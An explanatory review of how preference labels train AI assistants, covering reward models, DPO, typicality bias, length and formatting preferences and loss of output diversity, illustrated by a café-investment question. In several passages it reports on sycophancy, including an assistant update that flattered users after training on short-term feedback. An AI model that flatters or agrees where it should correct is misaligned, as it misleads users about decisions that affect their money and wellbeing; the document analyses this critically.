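# Meeting user expectations versus serving user interests in preference-trained models

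## How a preference label becomes a training signal

Companies that build AI assistants start from a base model, a language model that has learned only to continue text, and then train it to answer people. In one part of this later training, called preference training, a rater reads two answers to the same request and records which is better. This record is a preference label, and the developer uses it to adjust the model so that it writes more answers like the preferred one. The method suits tasks such as explanation, conversation or advice, where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. But a rater may pick an answer because it will help the user, or because it is what the rater expected to read.

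Suppose a user with $40,000 in savings asks how to leave a salaried job and put the money into a friend's café, which has monthly sales of $20,000 and monthly rent of $9,000. One answer congratulates the user and lays out a plan for giving notice, registering the partnership and setting a marketing budget. Another points out that rent at 45 percent of sales leaves too little for food and wages, and advises keeping both the job and the money until the landlord agrees to a lower rent. The user expected the plan and won't welcome the warning, but the warning is the better answer. People do bring such questions to chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that users had started to turn to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year before.

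### From two answers to a label

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answered requests instead of merely continuing them. For each prompt, the contractors then ranked four to nine answers written by models of this kind, from best to worst. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six pairs and nine gave 36.

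Each pair contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. The contractors also recorded other information, including a quality score from 1 to 7 and whether an answer made up facts or gave harmful advice, but the next step of training used only the order. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the same loss of detail in other early work, where raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale and the developers then reduced each mark to a win or loss. So a rater who picks the congratulation for its cheerful tone and a rater who picks it for its thorough list of steps produce identical pairs.

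As Lambert points out, a "chosen" answer is one judged better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of the answers may be wrong. Developers prefer to collect labels on answers from the model they are training, or from a closely related one, so raters are unlikely to see an answer that the model rarely writes.

### From labels to a score

Raters cannot judge every answer that an assistant produces during training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

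P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If the reward model scores the congratulation 1.5 and the warning 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent, that a rater picks the congratulation. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater picked the congratulation and 1.31 if the rater picked the warning. Training changes the reward model to lower the average loss over all the pairs. If 73 of 100 raters pick the congratulation, a gap of about 1 fits their labels best, whatever their reasons were.

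The reward model's prediction of which answer is preferred depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score has no natural zero, and a comparison of two bad answers trains the model in the same way as a comparison of two good ones. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero by shifting all scores so that the answers written by contractors averaged zero.

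Treating choices as scores requires several assumptions. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) list some that the method inherits from economics and control theory, including that preferences can be measured as quantities and that a higher reward corresponds to better behavior. They also point out that the reward model pools the labels of many crowdworkers, whose wishes may conflict. In the café question, the doubtful assumption is the one about higher rewards. A higher score means that raters are more likely to choose the answer. Whether the answer is also better for the user depends on how well the raters could judge that.

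### From the score to a changed assistant

In the last step the assistant receives a prompt and writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Left to itself, the algorithm would push the assistant towards whatever text happens to score highest, including text unlike anything the raters ever compared. Developers therefore charge a penalty for straying. The objective is to maximize

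E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the assistant π, π₀ is the model from which training started, and E is the average over prompts and answers. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model and is zero when they have not moved at all. The number β sets the price of moving. In words: raise the average score, but pay for every departure from the starting point.

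Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the assistant in the range of text where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety where the assistant might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring answer. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still starts from the same objective and Bradley-Terry loss.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

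Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, and a smaller β makes that factor grow faster. The warning about the rent can therefore be rare in the finished assistant because raters did not favor it or because the starting model seldom wrote it.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the score, getting β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The developer can then compute the loss directly from the labeled pairs and the probabilities that the two models assign to each answer. Every update raises the probability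 of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the assistant currently orders wrongly. DPO also removes the need to sample new answers during training. It does not change the labels, so whatever swayed the raters still influences the assistant.

Preference labels are no longer the only signal at this stage. Lambert divides the training that follows the base model into imitation of written answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a check such as a test suite or a proof checker replaces an opinion. OpenAI combines several reward signals for ChatGPT, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and the relative weights shape the model's behavior. No test suite exists for advice about a café, so training on such advice depends on somebody's judgment.

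### Who the raters are

Many raters are paid annotators who play the part of a user. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt intended and to skip prompts that were too unclear. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, the instructions told them to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. An annotator can read closely, look for false statements and apply written rules. The rules matter, since the contractors put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. But an annotator knows the user only through the prompt and cannot find out whether the user has other savings or how reliable the friend is. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor may misread what the user meant, and that their contractors could not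 see the setting in which an answer would be used. They also stopped asking contractors to mark answers as potentially harmful, because this required too much speculation about how people would use the answers.

A real user knows what the question meant and the circumstances behind it. The best-known public collection of users' votes comes from the platform described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which they built to rank models. Visitors write their own prompts, read answers from two unnamed models side by side, and then pick a winner, declare a tie or reject both answers as bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Companies show users similar pairs inside their own products, and some use the choices for training while others use them only to evaluate models.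 Users can also give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer, a simpler form of feedback that records approval without any comparison. OpenAI added such data from ChatGPT as a reward signal in an April 2025 update.

When users vote on an answer, they don't yet know how following it will turn out. The would-be café owner can say whether an answer addresses the plan, but not whether the café will survive the winter. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of what went wrong with the April update, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users also have a stake in hearing that they are right. Lambert, inspired by John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers. Separating the two roles could reduce the labels' bias toward agreement, but it discards what the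 writer knows and makes long conversations impractical to label, because each turn would have to wait for somebody else's choice.

The remaining kind of rater is an AI judge, a language model that compares answers, often by following a written rubric. AI judges are cheap enough to check the café's arithmetic in every pair of a very large dataset, which would usually be too expensive with contractors. According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public, and leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. An AI judge normally works from the same text as an annotator, so it has no more information about the user's life. Its standard of a good answer comes from the rubric and from its own training, which may have included human preference labels.

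### User interest and the three kinds of expectation

User interest means what benefits the user once the facts and consequences are clear, as opposed to what the user approves of at the time. The distinction comes from philosophy. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates several things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what the person's behavior shows they prefer), informed preferences (what the person would want if rational and well informed), interest or well-being, and moral values. A vote between two answers is closest to a revealed preference, and Gabriel gives several reasons why it can differ from what is good for the person. People may not know what a choice will lead to, may be addicted, may give too little weight to the future, or may want little because they are used to having little. *The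 Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person can click on a link without benefiting from it.

The café user's problem is of the first sort, because the user is missing a fact about rents. But in other cases, Gabriel notes, a fully informed person can still want something self-destructive, and an act such as theft can serve a person's interest and still be wrong. User interest is therefore only part of what an assistant should care about. Nobody can observe it directly, which is a large part of the reason for collecting preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defends the practice up to a point: people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about those things and can stand in for them, but they should not become the target themselves.

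An expectation is what a rater anticipates before checking. It can concern the wording, the conclusion or the outcome.

An expectation about wording concerns how a good answer sounds and looks, such as familiar phrases, a customary length, or a list where lists are usual. Researchers measure familiarity by the probability a base model assigns to a text, and a preference for the more probable of two equally good answers is called typicality bias. An expectation about the conclusion is a view the rater already holds, such as the belief that joining the café is a good idea. Sycophancy is when an assistant agrees or flatters where it should correct or qualify. An expectation about the outcome is a forecast of how things will go if the user follows the answer. A rating given at the time of this forecast is a foresight rating, and one given after the rater has seen what following the answer led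 to is a hindsight rating.

Information systems research has long tied satisfaction to expectation. Under expectation-confirmation theory, which Chen and colleagues apply to chatbots, people judge a product by comparing its performance with what they expected, so the same answer can please one reader and disappoint another. The theory concerns the general level of quality a person is used to, while the café user expected one particular answer. In both cases, the person's expectations help decide the label.

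Meeting a user's expectations is often the help the user wanted. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A poem that follows this rule is better than one that does not, and a developer can build the preference pair automatically. The InstructGPT instructions count it as helpful to use clear language and to answer the question a user meant to ask, even if the user worded it badly. A user's existing belief is often true, and a sensible forecast is better than none. But under the InstructGPT instructions, if a question falsely assumes that a politician went to prison, the answer should reject the premise rather than meet the expectation.

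The rater gives a single label to the congratulatory reply in the café case, which has both useful and harmful features. Its numbered steps are easy to follow, and any user with a sound plan would welcome them. But it also endorses a decision the user had already made and promises success, which the rent makes unlikely.

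## Do raters prefer familiar wording?

The congratulatory answer in the café case has the usual style of such answers, with a warm opening and numbered steps. If raters reward that style in itself, a plain warning is at a slight disadvantage, however sound it is.

Psychologists have shown in simpler settings that people favor what they have met before, which is called the mere-exposure effect. In experiments that Robert Zajonc published in 1968, students pronounced invented words, some once or twice and others as many as 25 times. Zajonc then told the students the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each meaning was. They guessed better meanings for the words they had pronounced more often.

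Related work is about processing fluency, or how easily a person takes something in. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the statements true more often when they were easy to read.

In both experiments the researchers chose which items would be familiar or legible, so differences in item quality could not explain the result. But the participants judged single words and one-line statements. We would need preference data to tell whether familiarity and legibility also sway somebody comparing two pages of financial advice.

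### A reward with a term for typicality

The main attempt to measure the effect in such data comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. They were looking for the reason that assistants give a narrower range of answers than base models do, and they suspected the labels. They write the reward behind the labels as a sum:

r = r_true + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε

As before, x is the prompt and y is the answer. The term r_true is how good the answer really is at the task. The measure of typicality, π_ref(y | x), is the probability that a base model, trained on an enormous amount of human writing, assigns to the answer given the prompt. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so its logarithm is a sum. The logarithm is negative, and closer to zero when the answer is more probable.

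The weight α sets how much typicality affects raters' preferences. A positive α means raters prefer typical text, which is typicality bias. If α is zero, they are indifferent to typicality, and a negative α would mean they prefer unusual text.

Zhang and colleagues call ε noise. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. If answers A and B are equally good, the Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that the log odds that a rater picks A over B equal α times the difference between the answers' log probabilities. Estimating α requires pairs of equally good answers.

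### The matched pairs in HelpSteer

Zhang and colleagues looked for such pairs in a public dataset described in *HelpSteer* (2023). About 200 annotators in the United States rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored answers one at a time instead of choosing between them, but comparing the helpfulness scores of two answers to the same prompt can stand in for a choice.

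In this test, correctness stands in for r_true and helpfulness for r. Zhang and colleagues found 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating. They computed each answer's average log probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted a regression to predict which answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so the association is very unlikely to be due to chance.

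The effect is moderate. When one answer is more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher rating rise by a factor of 1.42 with Llama and 1.47 with GLM. If the odds were otherwise even, it would have a 59 or 60 percent chance of getting the higher rating. Zhang and colleagues report an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points, but that is for a change twice as large, from one standard deviation less typical than the rival to one standard deviation more typical.

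Suppose the congratulation's wording is one standard deviation more familiar than the warning's. This raises the congratulation's score by about 0.35 relative to the warning's, compared with a gap of 1 in the previous section's example. A warning that would otherwise have won 59 votes in 100 would now get 50, but a warning that raters thought far better would still win.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor, and α fell only slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49. Both versions predict which answer was rated more helpful, so they cannot include pairs that tied on helpfulness. The percentages therefore describe only pairs in which annotators saw some difference in helpfulness, and would be smaller if ties counted as half a win for each answer.

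The regression also measures typicality slightly differently from the formula. The formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, which drops with every added token, so a long answer nearly always counts as less typical than a short one. The regression uses the average per token, which avoids this but tends to favor long answers, because a base model usually predicts later tokens better when it has more text to go on. If annotators like longer answers for other reasons, α partly reflects that preference.

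### Four more datasets

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler test on four other datasets. They took 2,500 preference pairs from each and counted how often a base model assigned a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one. They did this with five base models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. If typicality and preference were unrelated, the rate would be 50 percent.

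| Dataset | Source of the labels | Chosen answer was the more probable one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6 to 56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2 to 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5 to 60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | People and AI | 58.8 to 61.7% |

The paper's text gives the rates as 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest of the 20 rates in the latest revision's chart is 1.6 points above. That rate is for the summaries under one small model. With 2,500 pairs, the sampling error is about two points in either direction, so the rate is compatible with no preference.

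Half of the datasets are also poor evidence of what people prefer. *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues) describes more than a million pieces of feedback, all from GPT-4, and AI judges may themselves prefer predictable text. Skywork mixes human and AI labels and draws on HelpSteer2, so its result is not independent of the one in the row above. People labeled the other two datasets, HelpSteer2 and the summaries. The rates for HelpSteer2 are clearly above chance, and those for the summaries are lower under all five base models.

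None of these rates controls for quality. A competent base model gives a correct sum a higher probability than a wrong one, and raters prefer the correct sum too. So the model would give the chosen answer the higher probability more than half the time even if raters cared only about arithmetic. Larger base models mostly produced higher rates. On HelpSteer2, for example, the rate was 56.2 percent with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 59.8 percent with the 70-billion-parameter one. Larger models may measure familiarity better, but they also encode more knowledge, so their probabilities should track quality better too, and that alone would make the rates rise with size.

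### What equal correctness leaves open

The matched pairs are better evidence because they remove at least the differences in correctness that annotators recorded. But two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. For example, one may contain a garbled sentence but nothing false. A base model assigns that sentence a low probability, and an annotator rates the answer less helpful, so the pair raises α even though the annotator did not choose familiar wording over quality.

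Zhang and colleagues adjust only for correctness in the regressions they report, although they could also have included HelpSteer's coherence and verbosity ratings alongside typicality. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that in the original HelpSteer dataset, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence and 0.26 with verbosity (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). The correctness rating is also a coarse measure, a whole number from 0 to 4, so two answers that both get a 3 may not be equally accurate.

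They explain that a matched test was not feasible on the four other datasets because most of them lack separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. HelpSteer2 does have both. It would also be a more demanding test, because correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94 there, which leaves much less of the helpfulness rating for typicality to explain.

Improbable text is often bad. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites experiments with sampling temperature, a setting that, when raised, makes a model choose unlikely words more often. Higher temperature was only weakly related to how novel readers found the writing, and more strongly related to how incoherent it was. The paper also cites evidence that the quality of generated text is lower for both the most and the least probable texts, and that human writing is not at the most probable end. The term α · log π_ref is linear, so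 it always scores more typical text higher. It can be a fair approximation over the range of answers that annotators saw, but not over all possible text.

Another difficulty is that the base model's probability depends on an answer's content as well as its wording. If people who ask for help with a plan usually get it, an answer that tells the user to keep the job is improbable however it is phrased. A positive α could therefore reflect a preference for the usual advice rather than the usual phrases. The base model's probability also doesn't measure what is familiar to a particular rater. A nurse and an accountant find different phrases familiar, but π_ref is the same for both.

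Some of the effect may serve the user, because text in ordinary words and a customary order takes less effort to read. People in the experiment with colored statements were wrong to let legibility affect their judgments of truth, but legibility matters a good deal when somebody has to follow six steps for registering a partnership.

A direct test would present the same claims in more and less predictable words, make sure that readers understand both versions equally well, and ask people which they prefer. No one seems to have published such a test on people, and no independent group seems to have repeated the HelpSteer regression. *Verbalized Sampling*, the paper's 2026 conference version, still calls typicality bias a "fundamental, pervasive" cause of narrow answers in its abstract. The published measurements support the weaker claim that human ratings correlate with base-model probability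 after adjusting for correctness. It is unknown how much of this correlation comes from a preference for familiar wording.

Two studies come closer to testing this directly, though neither measured how typical the wording was. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared passages written by scientists with versions that a language model had reworded. They tended to prefer the reworded versions, especially for clarity and excitement, but they preferred the original for a substantial share of texts and had no clear preference for many others. Individuals also differed sharply. Some found the scientists' wording clearly more trustworthy and authentic, while others strongly favored the model's. Participants suspected a model was involved when they saw little variety in vocabulary and sentence length. Such uniformity is a mark of predictable prose, and not everyone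 who noticed it thought it made the text worse.

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) asked participants to assess a human annotator's and an AI's comments on ableist passages. Participants agreed with both about equally when judging individual sentences. When asked which set of comments they preferred overall, 44 percent chose the AI's, 23 percent chose the human's, and the rest were undecided. The researchers attributed the gap to style and structure. That is plausible, but they did not vary style separately, and the AI's suggested corrections had scored higher than the human's in most comparisons, which may also explain the preference.

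### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Coarser features of form, such as length or list formatting, are easier to isolate than typicality because researchers can change them by rewriting an answer. Researchers have studied length the longest. In *A Long Way to Go*, from the early years of RLHF, Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF then brought. This finding applies to the reward models and datasets of the time, and more recent measurements of length's effect on human labels vary widely.

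HelpSteer2 shows one of the weakest effects of length. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2, and the correlation between character count and helpfulness was only 0.08. Answers in HelpSteer were shorter on average, so extra length there may more often have added something that was missing. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also reports a consistent but modest preference for longer answers, and finds that length, sentiment and politeness each have little influence on their own.

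The largest recent figure comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practicing lawyers compared legal work that a model had written at three levels of quality. The lawyers chose the higher level 67 percent of the time. The better work was usually also longer, so the researchers generated new versions of the lower-quality work to reverse which was longer, and collected 300 more comparisons from returning lawyers. About 66 percent of the original preference above chance was associated with length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the excellent work as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues also warn against treating the whole 66 percent as bias, because careful legal work covers exceptions, which takes space. Still, the lawyers spent a median of less than two minutes on each comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that some of this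 speed may come from shortcuts such as picking the longer document.

People tend to dislike extra length that adds nothing else. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human preferences with those of four reward models on pairs of answers built to differ in one feature, such as length. To make each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both answers had therefore been rewritten, so signs of rewriting could not distinguish them. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

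People preferred the longer version in 34 percent of the pairs that tested length, while the reward models preferred it in 60 percent. People preferred the version with technical jargon in 21 percent of the jargon pairs, and the reward models did in 48 percent. The reward models preferred vague answers, which touched on many aspects of a question without detail on any, about 61 percent of the time, and people preferred them far less often. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

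Lists were the exception. The reward models chose the more structured version in about 90 percent of pairs, and people chose it about as often.

These human figures are less firm than the contrast suggests. The three judges were unanimous on only about one in six of the length pairs that produced a majority. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions were about language technology and needed expert knowledge, but they knew what they were testing. The results also depend on the rewriting instructions. The length instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which invites padding. The jargon instruction was to use language suited to a technical audience, although the questions came from ordinary users. A preference against padding is compatible with the lawyers' preference for long documents, since the extra pages in those documents may have added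 substance.

A smaller study found a much weaker preference for formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave two people, one of them its first author, 30 pairs of answers with and without markdown, the notation that produces headings, bullet points and bold type on a chat screen. They preferred the formatted version 57 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so they may have had no preference. Four of five AI judges favored the formatted versions more than the two people did, by 17 to 40 points. People probably like a list when the content falls into steps, as the café plan does, but 30 pairs are too few to establish how much they like formatting in itself.

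Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of the reward models' preferences in their training data, the Skywork collection. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list, the label favored that answer 65.5 percent of the time, and when only one had jargon, 54.4 percent of the time. They describe these labels as human choices, although the collection is partly AI-labeled. By contrast, people shown jargon in isolation rejected it four times out of five. In ordinary answers, technical terms often come with expertise, and a label for the whole answer does not separate the two. A reward model trained on such labels can therefore learn to score the terms highly even when the expertise is missing.

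## How training enlarges a small preference for the typical

The preference for typical answers in HelpSteer was moderate. Training can make such a preference much stronger, because the algorithm pushes the assistant toward whatever scores higher instead of matching how often raters chose each kind of answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a major reason why assistants repeat themselves. In their example, a user asks for a joke about coffee five times and gets the same joke each time.

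### The formula and a worked example

The derivation starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β). Zhang and colleagues take the base model as the starting model, so π₀ is π_ref. They then replace r with their sum of true quality, typicality and noise:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp([r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)] / β) / Z(x)

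The exponential of a sum is a product, so each term becomes a separate factor. The typicality factor is exp((α/β) · log π_ref), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the π_ref already at the front adds 1 to the power. The noise factor cancels, as it did in the comparison of two answers. This leaves

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If α is zero, γ is 1, and only quality changes the probabilities. If α is positive, γ is above 1 and the gaps between common and rare answers widen. Of two equally good answers, one that was twice as probable becomes 2^γ times as probable.

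Suppose four coffee jokes are equally funny, and the base model tells them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The quality factor is the same for all four, so it drops out. At γ = 3, where α is twice β, the cubes of these probabilities are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001. They add up to 0.1, so the trained assistant tells the jokes 64, 27, 8 and 1 percent of the time. At γ = 10, it tells the most common joke about 95 percent of the time. Two people who each ask the base model for a joke have a 30 percent chance of hearing the same one. That chance rises to 49 percent at γ = 3 and 90 percent at γ = 10.

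A better answer can still win. According to the formula, a rare answer B overtakes a common answer A when

r_true(B) − r_true(A) > (α + β) · log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B))

Suppose the base model writes the café congratulation four times as often as the warning, with α at 0.2 and β at 0.1, so that γ is again 3. For the trained assistant to write both equally often, the warning needs a quality advantage of 0.3 × log 4, or 0.42. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it has that advantage if 60 percent of raters would pick it on quality alone. If 73 percent would, the advantage is 1, and the fully trained assistant writes the warning more than 300 times as often as the congratulation. Typicality therefore matters most when answers are nearly equal in quality. Zhang and colleagues call it a tiebreaker and expect it to matter most in tasks such as creative writing, where many answers are about equally good.

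Dividing by β enlarges any consistent preference in the labels, not only a preference for typical text. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 0.3 between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by 20, compared with before training. A mild preference among raters for lists or correct arithmetic would also narrow the assistant's output, so a loss of variety after preference training does not prove typicality bias.

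### Why the measured α does not fit the formula

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) gives a β of 0.1 for Zephyr, an open assistant built on the base model Mistral 7B. Combining that value with the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 for α would make γ equal to 6.7, and the most common coffee joke would then have 87 percent of the probability.

But the 0.57 is a weight on the average log probability per token. The formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, which is that average multiplied by the number of tokens, so the fitted α has to be divided by the number of tokens. If each joke is 15 tokens long, the matching α is 0.038, γ is 1.38, and the most common joke rises from 40 percent to only 45 percent. For answers of 200 tokens, γ is about 1.03. If the answers differ in length, no single γ describes the result.

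Even a γ this close to 1 can have a considerable effect on long answers. Small differences per token add up over 200 tokens, so the base probabilities of two answers can be many orders of magnitude apart, and even a slight change in the exponent matters. At β = 0.1, full optimization raises the HelpSteer odds factor of 1.42 to the tenth power, which multiplies the odds of an answer over a rival one standard deviation less typical by about 33. If the HelpSteer association is a real preference for typical wording, it could shift an assistant's writing a good deal, though not in the way the coffee example suggests.

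The formula is an even rougher guide to real training because developers stop long before the exact optimum. Zephyr's DPO, for example, made only one pass over about 60,000 pairs. Developers also start preference training from a model that has already learned to imitate example answers, rather than from the base model. The typicality term therefore acts on that model's probabilities, which may already be narrow.

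### Narrowing before any preference label

A base model learns from novels, manuals, forum posts and many other kinds of text. Imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning, uses example answers from far fewer sources, and a model that learns to predict them concentrates its probability on similar answers. This reduces variety before anyone has compared two answers, so preference labels don't directly cause that loss.

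Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this loss in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy after every stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The developers had trained the "Think" version to imitate about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models. This imitation training removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed another 4 points. The "Instruct" version started from the Think model as it was before DPO and was trained to imitate about 2.2 million answers from more varied sources. Its diversity rose from 38 to 62 percent of the base level, and DPO then lowered it by 23 points.

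DPO thus removed far more variety from the version that had more left after imitation training. The two versions were also trained on somewhat different preference pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting point. But the recovery in the Instruct version is hard to explain unless the imitated examples matter a great deal.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, place the origin earlier still, in the base model. They asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When the Llama 3.1 8B base model completed a sentence about time, its images ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When a cheerful assistant's opening preceded the same sentence, 87 percent of its metaphors compared time to a river, and 85 percent of the Olmo 3 base model's compared it to a thief. Part of a base model's variety may therefore come from uncertainty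 about what kind of text it is continuing, which an assistant's opening removes without any further training.

Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on other topics. The model again settled on favorite images for most topics. After they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the river still appeared in 48 percent of answers. The model adopted the sandwich metaphor only when they repeated the example five to seven times. They conclude that imitation data can amplify a model's existing favorites but not introduce new ones, though their repetition test suggests that enough data can do both. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's stock material about an Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories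 in the data used after base training.

The metaphors also fit the sharpening formula poorly. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so among equally good answers, the base model's most common one should stay the most common. In the Llama family, the most common metaphor for a topic sometimes changed between the base model, the researchers' fine-tuned version and Meta's finished assistant. Raters may have judged some metaphors better than others, or the most common metaphor may depend on how the model is prompted, but five topics are too few to tell.

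The formula's typicality term rewards predictable writing, so a more direct test of the formula is whether the writing becomes more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this in Zephyr and in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. At every stage of training, each family wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers computed the average surprise per token (the negative logarithm of the token's probability) under the other family's base model, so no model scored its own family's writing.

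OLMo 2's stories were 9.2 percent less surprising than its base model's after imitation training, 7.0 percent less after DPO and 7.7 percent less at the end of training. Zephyr's were 24.9 percent less surprising than its base model's after imitation training and 24.0 percent less after DPO. Essentially all of the drop in surprise came before preference training, and DPO slightly reversed it.

This result is evidence against a large role for typicality bias, at least in Zephyr. Zephyr's DPO training used UltraFeedback, where the chosen answer also tended to be the more probable one. If training had enlarged that preference, Zephyr's stories should have become more predictable to a separate base model, but they didn't. However, the test is small, and the preference may not hold for stories, because UltraFeedback covers many kinds of request besides fiction.

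DPO did change the writing in another way, apparently moving the stories toward a house style that the base model had no special tendency to produce. The researchers measured each story's surprise under the OLMo 2 family's finished model and subtracted its surprise under the family's base model, so a negative number means the finished model predicts the story better. The difference was +0.434 for the base model's stories, −0.121 after imitation training and −0.567 after DPO. Some of this change reflects a general chatbot style, since Zephyr's finished model gave broadly similar results on the same stories, but most of it was specific to OLMo 2.

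### Studies that blame DPO

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) had OLMo and OLMo 2 models write 50 stories for each of 53 prompts from an online writing forum, and concluded that DPO reduced diversity most. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) used the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models on general requests and found that imitation training reduced diversity more than DPO did. Its diversity score measures how poorly a separate base model predicts an answer when given the other answers, with a deduction for incoherence. The score fell from 0.481 to 0.329 during imitation training, then to 0.286 during DPO.

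Different prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave every model the first 20 tokens of a human-written story, which kept the base models on task. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, the base model received only the request, while the trained models received it in their chat format. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that the chat format usually lowered diversity even for the same model, so some of the apparent loss of diversity from imitation training may come from the chat format.

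*I've Seen How This Goes* preregistered the prediction that DPO would reduce diversity because preference data carries typicality bias. Average diversity did fall, but any other consistent preference in the labels would lead to the same prediction.

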